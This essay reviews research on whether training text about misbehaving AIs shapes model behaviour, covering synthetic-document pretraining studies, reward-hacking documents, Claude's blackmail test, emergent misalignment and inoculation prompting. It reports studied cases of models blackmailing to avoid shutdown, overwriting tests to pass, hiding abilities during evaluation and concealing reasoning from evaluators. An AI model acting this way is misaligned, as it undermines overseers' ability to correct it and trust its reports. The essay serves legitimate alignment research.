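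### Quoting abuse in order to condemn it

Developers of hate-speech filters face a related problem in judging a writer's attitude. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Cats purr" uses the word "cats", while "'Cats' has four letters" mentions it. Someone who quotes an insult to object to it is mentioning the insult, but a filter that looks for the insult will flag the objection too.

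Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. In each pair of texts they used, one made a hateful or false claim and the other replied to it. GPT-4, the best model overall, mistook 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation for uses of the harmful language. When asked only whether each text was hateful or misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 and 10 per cent of the replies respectively. It was less likely to err when a reply used blunt words such as "lies" and "fake" than when the disapproval was subtle.

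When the team explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it flagged far fewer of the replies to hate speech, only 1.6 per cent. The share of real hate speech it caught fell slightly, from 80 to 78 per cent.

The models in that study are now outdated. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a newer test from 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against a woman, but only one condemns it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. On these 72 pairs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93 per cent of individual sentences correctly but only 82 per cent of pairs. A frontier language model got all 72 pairs right.

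That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sentences come from templates and Yadav and Bhardwaj call the frontier model an "author-model ceiling", which suggests that it helped to write them. In their main example, they label "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as harmless. In translation, however, the first sentence could be reporting an insult, so a coder who distinguishes depiction from endorsement might not accept that label.

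The pair score would still be useful for testing coders of AI stories. A coder who flags every story in which an AI deceives would correctly label every story that endorses the deception but fail every pair.

The comparison with hate speech is limited, though. All the replies Gligorić and colleagues used oppose the language they mention, but people can also quote an insult with approval. Stories about AI deception nearly always describe the act rather than perform it, so we can't tell a story's stance just from knowing that it "mentions" deception. Moderators also have a different reason to care about attitude. They need to judge whether a writer is abusing somebody, and a person who condemns a slur isn't. Neither study tested the separate question of whether readers are less likely to repeat a slur when they read it in a sentence that condemns it.

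### Letting evidence set the weight of context

For labels meant to track influence, the violence researchers' method is the better model. They recorded context separately from the act, then used evidence about viewers to decide which features increased influence and which reduced it. Keeping the labels separate also let others revise the categories later. The original team had grouped characters who were both good and bad with the good ones, and Hwang could separate them again without watching the programmes.

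The weights don't transfer easily from one kind of screen behaviour to another. The violence researchers expected admirable perpetrators to be the more dangerous examples, but Tanski and colleagues found that, exposure for exposure, villains had the stronger link with viewers' smoking. The difference may come from the films or the audiences rather than the acts. Either way, a project on AI deception would have little basis for borrowing a weight from either field.

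It would have even less reason to assume that a language model responds as a viewer does. Children may copy a character they admire, and seeing a victim's pain may deter them, but a villain's disgrace may not deter a model. Models are easier to experiment on, though. Researchers can train copies of the same model on different texts and compare how they behave, but they couldn't randomly assign thousands of children to grow up watching either smoking heroes or smoking villains.

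## Does reading about misbehaving AIs change how a model behaves?

Tice and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They trained several language models from scratch on almost the same web text, varied only the material about AI, and compared how often each model chose to misbehave. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the systems companies now sell. Each model cost roughly $35,000 to train, so the team could afford several.

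### Four models and a two-choice test

Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in pretraining and the rest in "midtraining", a shorter stage with better text and some multiple-choice questions. One model got the unfiltered web text. For another, the team removed every document flagged by their keyword filter, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

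The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, including the one about an AI that builds its successor. In each, the model played an AI choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown.

The team based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each set of synthetic documents covered these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them, to test whether a model had learned anything beyond the situations it had read about.

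The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the team had post-trained the models and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Material about AI | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
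| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios but may not carry over much further. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both groups of scenarios in the same style, and the synthetic documents, like the test, have an AI weigh two actions and pick one. The team also gave the finished models further training on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, which is known to make models misbehave in general. The model trained on the documents about well-behaved AIs was no more resistant to this than the others.

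The misalignment documents had a much smaller effect. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51 per cent does not indicate a preference for misbehaviour. The textbook score did not change.

The effect was clearer when the team added the documents late in training. A model trained on them only during midtraining chose the misaligned action in 67 per cent of the article scenarios and 60 per cent of the textbook ones. When the team instead added them in a final billion tokens of training, the rates were about 73 and 68 per cent. These scores are well above chance, although the models were trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. These results are the study's best evidence that text about misbehaving AIs can make a model choose to misbehave.

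The team trained each model only once. Their error margins of one or two percentage points cover only differences in how they worded and ordered the questions, so two models trained on identical text might differ by more.

### The bad example that seemed to help

All four models then went through the same post-training. The model trained on alignment documents still did best, scoring 25 points better than the unfiltered model. But the model trained on misalignment documents throughout its training now did better than both the unfiltered and filtered models. This result also held for the textbook scenarios, and under every set of instructions the team gave the models. A developer who had removed the misalignment documents as harmful would have got a worse score.

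Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of a behaviour may represent it more distinctly, giving post-training a clearer target. They cite similar findings about toxic text but didn't test the explanation here. Timing would have to be part of the explanation, because the models trained on the misalignment documents late did worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, at 42 and 43 per cent.

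Oddly, this model's rate of misaligned choices had fallen substantially early in midtraining, before post-training began, even though the proportion of misalignment documents in its training data hadn't changed. The team found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop. With a single training run, it's hard to know how far to trust the improvement.

If the result is real, it makes it harder to design a label that tracks a document's influence on a model. The same kind of document made the final model better or worse depending on when it appeared in training, which coders can't tell from the text.

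### What was the attitude of the misalignment documents?

The instructions for writing the synthetic documents specified what the AI did and required an explanation of why it did so and why it rejected the alternative. They didn't specify approval or disapproval, which left the attitude up to the models writing the documents.

The published samples differ a good deal in stance. One is a textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a test. Its title calls it a cautionary case study, and its opening says the aim is not to endorse deception. Another is a summary of an invented film in which an AI conceals part of its reasoning from evaluators so it can keep doing good. The summary presents this as a careful moral judgement. A coder would probably label the chapter condemning and the film summary mixed, or even endorsing.

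The experiment compares an act with its opposite. The chapter and the film went into the same set, so the scores measure their combined effect and can't show which did more to change the model.

### What the filter removed

The filtered model chose the misaligned action in 31 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. This may be better evidence about ordinary text, because the team took material out instead of adding documents they had designed, but how to interpret the result depends on what the filter removed.

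One stage searched for the names of fictional villains, AI companies and AI safety organisations, and for technical terms such as "large language model". The other searched for a word such as "robot" paired with a negative word, to find negative mentions of intelligent non-human entities.

That second stage is a crude stand-in for stance, because the negative word could refer to anything in the document. One list of negative words includes "goals", so the filter could remove a report on a robot football match. The published examples of removed text include a news item about military ethics that opens with a robot for finding land mines, and an article that calls AI perhaps the most powerful tool humans have, but "dangerous snake oil" when people misapply it.

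There was no corresponding list of positive words, so this stage of the filter could remove a warning about an AI's behaviour and keep praise for it. It would keep Story 2 if the award speech called Pilot an AI and praised its "initiative" without using a word on the negative lists. It would remove Story 3 if the inquiry called the AI's false log "dangerous".

The filter also removed a lot of text that tells no story, and technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent could come from losing warnings, admiring stories, news or research papers. Some of the drop may be unrelated to content, because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. The team averaged over both answer orders, so this tendency pulls a score towards 50 per cent.

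### Why did fiction do so little?

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues test fiction specifically, though only fiction with good AIs. They made two collections of stories and added each to the midtraining of a filtered model. The first contained 5,219 texts, most presumably novel-length, in which a language model had added a kindly AI to an out-of-copyright book. For example, one gives Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with a special symbol in place of a name.

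Neither collection reduced misaligned choices nearly as much as the synthetic documents did. The shorter stories helped somewhat when the team told the model that it was the being in the stories and not an AI. This suggests that the model had learned something about that character but didn't apply it to AIs in general.

The team offer several possible reasons. Their synthetic documents covered the same dangers as the test, while Huck's companion presumably never faced choices such as whether to copy itself to another server. A novel also spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other people. And a small model may be unable to generalise from kindness in a novel to honesty in a laboratory.

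The synthetic documents in the main experiment included some science fiction passages and film summaries, but the team give no separate results for them. They never trained a model on stories about AI villains alone, so the study doesn't show how much a novel like *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* would affect a model's behaviour.

### Documents about a Claude that cheats

Anthropic had earlier tested a narrower version of the same idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A coding assistant would be reward hacking if it rewrote a test so that its own code always passed. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

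They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. In one, Claude often reward hacks, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it, so the model had no examples to copy. Terms related to reward hacking appear about equally often in both sets. So if the sets affect a model differently, the cause is likely what they claim about Claude, not just their subject.

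The researchers further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that made cheating tempting. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained reward hacking and the percentage in which the model's written reasoning was about how to get the most reward.

| Model and behaviour | Before | After "Claude cheats" documents | After "Claude never cheats" documents |
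|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

In both models, documents about a cheating Claude raised reward hacking and documents about an honest Claude lowered it. The documents about a cheating Claude didn't raise it in another model, called L, and the researchers don't know why. The documents about an honest Claude didn't lower it in the smallest model, perhaps because that model often failed to stay on task.

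Some of the cheating was also rather mild. For a task about describing a painting, one criterion was whether the model used "overly complex or pretentious language", which an honest model might do too. Blatant cheating was rare. After minimal further training in how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on text about a cheating Claude tried to overwrite the test for its own code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set.

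Reward-seeking reasoning rose after both sets of documents, though much less after the set about an honest Claude. Hu and colleagues think it rose after that set because some of the documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The largest model seems to have started reasoning more about reward while cheating less. A label for influence would therefore have to specify which behaviour it covers, because a document can discourage an act and still encourage the reasoning that leads to it.

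### What survived further training?

The researchers then put the Haiku models through more realistic post-training, using either example conversations or reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers it produces. Both kinds removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it, and the increase in deception disappeared except under one version of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

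Subtler effects sometimes lasted. Models that had read about a cheating Claude still reward hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Models that had read about an honest Claude still reward hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after training on example conversations. Some changes in flattery also survived, with no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues expect that using both methods in turn, as companies normally do, would remove more of the effect.

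However, the cause of a behaviour can remain after the behaviour disappears. In a further experiment, example conversations first reduced reward-seeking to very low levels in all the models. The researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had apparently left a tendency that tests between the two stages didn't detect.

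### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Both studies used documents written specifically for them. Anthropic went further when it publicly attributed Claude's blackmail threats to stories that people had already written. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that explanation, supports some parts of it better than others.

In the blackmail test, Claude works for a fictional organisation and reads its emails. It learns that it is about to be shut down and that a man involved in the decision is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might not have covered this sort of situation. In the last case, Claude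 would have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

They favour the last explanation, and their experiments give it some support. Most of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats, while in the test it acts on its own and uses tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had improved the conduct of a character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

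The team also trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. The stories were openly fictional and weren't about blackmail. Just 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour on tests of this kind. A large collection of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

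The claim about science fiction is an inference from these measured results. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, much of which shows badly behaved AIs. They didn't test whether a model trained without science fiction would blackmail less, or whether one trained on additional stories about AI villains would blackmail more. The expectations could also have come from news reports, research on AI safety, or thrillers in which people blackmail one another.

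The success of the new stories doesn't show that reading about misbehaving AIs caused the misbehaviour, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The team got an even better result by training Claude on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which it gives users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour across three tests fell to about 1 per cent, but this doesn't mean Claude had threatened people because it had seen too few such conversations.

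Anthropic's stories show that fiction can change a model's conduct, an effect Tice and colleagues largely failed to find with their retold novels. Both the models and the writing differed. Anthropic's stories were about the AI's character, and many narrated its reasoning and feelings as it made a decision. Anthropic's researchers aren't sure which features mattered, and they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

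Under their instructions for writing these documents, the writing model could criticise the constitution but had to avoid any example of a model acting against the constitution, in case Claude learned that this is how models behave. Anthropic was thus using something like an act label, with no exception for examples that condemn the behaviour. The team report no test of whether this precaution was necessary.

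### Does post-training make the stories irrelevant?

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, an AI Futures Project essay written when Claude 4 was current, makes the case for not worrying. The group had a stake in the question, because critics had told it that publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* might help cause the misalignment they describe.

The group mainly argues that companies shape a model's values after pretraining. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. It even shares Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon in internet text. The group also expects companies to spend a growing share of computing power on training models to solve hard problems by trial and error. It thinks this training will give models a drive to succeed that has little to do with stories.

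The blackmail results fit this argument better than Anthropic's remark about science fiction might suggest, because a small amount of well-chosen post-training almost eliminated the behaviour, whatever its source. But they also show a gap in the argument, since Claude 4 behaved well in chats and still made threats in a situation that its safety training hadn't covered. A commenter on the essay had already suggested that a model falls back on characters from pretraining in unfamiliar situations.

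Tice and colleagues provide the most direct test, because their models differed in pretraining but had the same post-training. The four main models chose the misaligned action in between 9 and 34 per cent of the article scenarios, and the models trained on the misalignment documents late did so in 42 and 43 per cent. The AI Futures Project could fairly reply that this post-training was light by industry standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking. The study shows that the effects of pretraining can survive weak and poorly matched post-training, but not how much of them would survive the kind a large company uses.

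The group also points out that the researchers in the reward-hacking study added their documents after pretraining, when text has a stronger effect than it would in the middle of a huge corpus. The later experiments support this for misalignment documents. Before post-training, these had a far larger effect when they came last. But in the finished model, alignment documents worked about as well when spread through the whole of training as when added at the end.

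The group's claim that even simple post-training removed the effect is too strong. The group concedes one small exception in a footnote to the essay, and Hu and colleagues report several others, including the tendency that reappeared when the models had a chance to cheat.

Its last point is that one more story adds a negligible amount to the training data. None of these experiments contradicts that. Tice and colleagues used thousands of documents for each scenario, and Hu and colleagues used at least about 90 million tokens in each set and trained on them three times. This evidence gives a novelist no reason to fear that her story about a robot will corrupt a model. But a developer has to decide about all such stories together, and the AI Futures Project accepts that if later experiments show a serious problem, developers should fix it by cleaning their training data.

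## Does a story's attitude to the act change what a model learns?

A developer cleaning her training data must decide whether to treat Story 3, in which Pilot's false log leads to a collision, the same way as Story 4, in which it saves a crew. She can't settle this from the experiments on documents about AI, because Tice and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers varied the AI's conduct rather than the documents' attitude to it.

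A fair test would change only the story's attitude to the act. One model would train on stories that approve of an AI falsifying a log, and another on stories that contain the same scene but condemn it. The two sets would need to match in length, subject and how often they mention deception. Researchers would then measure how often each model deceives people.

Either result is plausible. Training raises the probability a model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The sentence in which Pilot enters a false reading is the same in both sets, so both could make the model slightly more likely to predict that AIs will lie. But the text before that sentence can make the lie easier to predict. If the story opens by calling Pilot a menace, the model can draw on what it has already learned about menacing machines, so training may change its predictions about AIs in general less.

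### The same code with a different request

Much of the evidence that context matters comes from experiments with computer code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

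*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from the same study. The assistant's answers stayed the same, but the users now asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misbehaviour. The original team reasoned that an assistant who supplies what a teacher asked for doesn't need bad intentions.

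The code is identical, but the request changes what the assistant is doing. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program is sabotage, while giving a teacher the flawed example she asked for is helping her. A coder using an act label for deception would flag only the sabotage. The control therefore shows that the same code can teach a model different things in different situations, but it doesn't test attitude, because it never pairs the sabotage with text that condemns it.

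The protection was also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and asked them eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. The models gave almost no misaligned answers, but when the team reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by adding a remark about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3 per cent.

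*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples. The teaching context kept the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects but didn't discourage the act itself. If stories work the same way, a model trained on a suitably framed account of Pilot's lie might be honest in most conversations but still falsify logs.

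### Permission to misbehave

Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction. Tan's team and another led by Nevan Wichers both introduced the method in 2025. Tan's team found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples reduced emergent misalignment on standard tests.

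Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then used reinforcement learning at Anthropic to train models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. When the instructions said cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but didn't go on to misbehave in other ways.

Jose and Stastny (2026) got a similar result in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating, and combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Five models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that an attempted replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models tested.

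Permission limited the spread of the behaviour, but so did the instruction that Tan and colleagues used, which calls the assistant evil and is closer to condemnation than approval. Endorsing an act may therefore not be what makes it safer to learn from. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of instruction give the model a reason to expect bad behaviour in that setting. If so, the instruction's attitude to the behaviour may matter very little.

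Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for their name in the format of the training questions, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The team trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these said they were Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers when the team left the instruction out, but in close to 100 per cent when the team included it.

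The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. The models seem to have connected the behaviour with the wording of the instruction more than with its meaning. If the same happened with stories, a model trained on stories that open with a warning about deceptive AI could become more deceptive whenever it read such a warning.

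That is speculation, and the effect was weaker in some other set-ups. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, it gave no misaligned answers under the opposite instruction. Under the exact training instruction, it gave them 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers.

### Warnings in documents

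All of this evidence comes from chat, where a model has learned to act on instructions. A warning in a document doesn't have the authority of an instruction. An informal experiment in 2026, which took only a few days, tested whether such a warning has any effect on models.

The experiment used synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on automated coding tests. A second set added notices to the start and end of each document, labelling its claims about the cheats as false. The experiment trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-30B, on one set or the other, then on 93 flawed coding problems where cheating could earn a reward. This second stage was run twice for each set and twice for a model trained on neither.

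The notices made little visible difference. When asked general questions, models from both groups mentioned the cheats far more often than the model that had seen no documents. In practice, both groups cheated at similar rates, although the rates varied between runs. The model that had seen no documents never learned to cheat.

This evidence is weak, partly because there were so few runs. The models also mostly used a simpler trick than the ones in the documents, so it is unclear how much the documents influenced their cheating. The model without documents is a poor comparison because it spent most of its practice learning the required answer format.

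The random settings used in training also mattered a lot, and changed which set of documents looked worse. Before the coding practice, two models trained on the plain documents scored 0.06 and 0.14 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, and two trained on the documents with notices scored 0.15 and 0.07.

The notices also stated that the documents were false, not that cheating is wrong. A story that condemns Pilot for lying still presents the lie as something that happened. The experiment therefore tests whether models take account of comments placed around a text, and gives only indirect evidence about whether they learn a moral judgement.

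### Documents that approve of cheating

Jose and Stastny did test a moral judgement, though only a favourable one. Before teaching Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and repair weak tests. They wanted to know whether these documents could give the same protection as an instruction.

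The model appeared to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more broadly than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above 0.36, the highest score without the documents.

One explanation is that ordinary pretraining text already connects cheating with bad character, and the documents failed to break the connection. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents may even have strengthened it. To test whether documents could shape later learning at all, they wrote another 19,000 that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model had no strong existing association between reward hacking and this kind of reasoning. After it learned to cheat, it reasoned this way much more often when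 answering ethical questions.

This suggests that a story's approval could have less effect when it contradicts what most other text implies about the act. A few stories that praise an AI's lie may not teach a model that good AIs lie, and might mainly reinforce the association between AIs and lying.

However, the study included no documents that condemn reward hacking, so it can't rule out that any large collection on the subject would have made the model worse, whatever its attitude. It also used only one model and one set of tasks. But it gives a good reason not to judge influence by asking a model for its opinions, since this model's answers were a poor guide to how it behaved after further training.

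### Does a model learn less from a villain?

Fiction often conveys attitudes through its characters, so a story's condemnation could also work by making the AI a villain whom the model doesn't imitate. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether models copy some characters more than others. Its stories are scenes of 500 to 1,000 words about people, with no AI characters.

In one experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories. Half featured a helpful, polite adviser and half featured a rival, who might be dismissive, sarcastic or secretly harmful. Each type of character had a harmless quirk. When told not to do something, one type would start talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers swapped the quirks in a second set of stories, in case bees were easier to learn.

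In ordinary chats afterwards, the model showed the helpful adviser's quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive adviser's about 10 per cent. It also showed the helpful adviser's quirk more often than that of the secretly harmful adviser, who seemed just as friendly. The model had learned both the helpful and the dismissive adviser's quirks, and used the one that fitted the character it was playing. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive adviser's quirk more often.

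So a villain's conduct may affect a model less in its normal role, but the model may still reproduce that conduct if something brings out the villain's character. But a quirk about bees isn't a moral act, and the main experiments don't compare stories that approve of a character's behaviour with stories that condemn it. They also can't show whether a model treats a scheming computer as a villain unlike itself or as a fellow AI.

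Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, give more reason to worry about villains. They trained two open models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One set of answers came from a model told to be evil, and the other was just wrong. The evil answers made the models much more malicious on other subjects. The wrong answers had almost no such effect, though they damaged the models' general knowledge more.

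That contrast may not hold for every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, created the wrong answers that Su and colleagues reused, and found that bad advice of this kind was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Either way, Su and colleagues trained the assistant to give evil answers as its own, whereas a story's villain usually has a name and a place in the plot that set it apart from the assistant.

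### Playing a part without being changed by it

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models trained to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. On the probes' scale, 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The researchers also challenged the models' false claims and checked whether the models relied on those claims in later reasoning.

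The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Ordinary role-play training used 300 answers written in character. Deeper character training used a written account of the character's outlook and had the model describe itself as that person. The third kind, training on bad medical advice, produced the emergently misaligned model.

| Training | Shift towards "true" for selected falsehoods | Defended false claims when challenged | Reasoned from false claims |
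|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary role-play training, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but its internal treatment of the character's false beliefs hardly changed. Models can evidently learn to speak as a character without adopting its beliefs.

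This needn't conflict with what Su and colleagues found. Sturgeon's team named the character in the model's instructions when testing it, so the model could treat Darwin as a part to play. Su and colleagues' evil models had no such cue that the evil belonged to someone else. Stories may be closer to Sturgeon's role-play, since they repeatedly identify Pilot as the one who lies.

The comparison is limited because Sturgeon and colleagues measured beliefs about facts, not a willingness to deceive, and their characters were historical people instead of villains. The misaligned model was tested on different falsehoods, many of them about atrocities. The team also acknowledges that the probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

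Wang and colleagues found a more direct connection with fiction and satire. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and looked for features that made the model misbehave when artificially strengthened. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Others in the top ten responded to satirical bad advice, sarcasm in fiction, and joking accounts of what not to do.

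The writers of such satire presumably don't want anyone to follow the advice, but GPT-4o seems to represent their jokes in a way that can contribute to real misbehaviour. This is a reason for caution about the award speech in Story 2. However, the finding doesn't show that training on satire caused the misbehaviour, because Wang and colleagues identified the texts that activate these features but didn't remove those texts from pretraining and retrain the model.

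### How much carries over to stories?

Effects found with chat and code may be weaker when the format changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. The rewritten examples caused less misalignment in both directions, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. Misaligned models also gave less malicious answers to questions further from their training examples, with distance measured using the original model's internal activity. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

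A story about a harbour has little in common with a request for business advice, so training on it could have little effect on how a model answers such a request. This fits the weak results that Tice and colleagues got from novels with kindly AI companions. But *Story Imprinting* shows that at least some conduct in stories carries over to chat.

Its researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of chats in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of the rude chats. The stories didn't include the test situations, but a scene of one person advising another is much closer to a chat than most novels are.

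Another experiment comes closer to separating attitude from conduct. The researchers first wrote conversations in which somebody gives good advice about spreadsheets or emotional support. They then added narration that used body language, never the adviser's own words, to suggest which of the two tasks the adviser enjoyed.

After training on stories with advisers who seemed to like spreadsheets, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 66 per cent of the time. The figure was 16 per cent when the advisers seemed to dislike spreadsheets and 43 per cent when the narration suggested neither. Models can therefore learn from an attitude that appears in the narration but not in the character's words or the quality of the help.

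Still, this was a character's feeling about a chore, not the story's stance on what the character did. Most of these experiments also trained the model to produce the stories as chat replies, which differs from how it would be trained on a novel in pretraining.

### The training-window problem

Pretraining usually splits a novel into segments. Tice and colleagues used segments of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so a 100,000-word novel would fill about 65 of them. If an AI deceives its makers in the third chapter and the condemnation comes in the last, the two will almost certainly fall in different segments.

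When the model predicts the words of the deception, it can use only the earlier text in the same segment. It may train on the ending at another time, but without the scene that the ending condemns. A coder who has read the whole book would label the book condemning, even though the segment containing the deception might read as neutral or even admiring.

Short stories can have the same problem. If a developer joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token story has about an even chance of being cut in two.

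Even within one segment, the position of the condemnation matters. A model can use a condemning opening to predict the lie that follows, but it has already predicted the lie by the time it reaches a condemning ending. The ending may still have an effect, because the model also learns to predict condemnation after a lie. It is unclear whether the model then lies less or only gets better at writing stories that end badly for liars.

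Longer segments reduce this problem. It is also smaller for famous works. A model will have been trained on many reviews and essays about HAL, for example, and may apply their judgements of him to a scene from *2001*, whereas an obscure story on a web forum has no such commentary.

### Matched stories about one lie

None of these experiments crosses the act with the story's attitude to it, but their methods could be combined to do so. Researchers could write eight sets of stories by varying three things:

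- **Act:** Pilot falsifies the log, or has the same opportunity and reports its faults honestly.
- **Stance:** the story endorses or condemns what Pilot did with the log.
- **Role:** Pilot is otherwise a hero who looks after crews, or a villain who bullies them.

Some combinations would be harder to write. In one, a cruel Pilot tells a lie that the story presents as right. In another, a kindly Pilot reports its faults, and the story treats this as a foolish betrayal of the crews who depend on it. These combinations are the most useful because act, stance and role usually go together in ordinary fiction.

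As in the spreadsheet stories, the researchers could write the scene with the log first and add the rest separately, so that the scene stays the same when the stance changes. Each story should fit in one training segment. Several coders should label each story's stance, and the researchers should drop any story the coders disagree on. A ninth set of stories, about harbours but with no AI facing such a choice, would show the effect of the setting alone.

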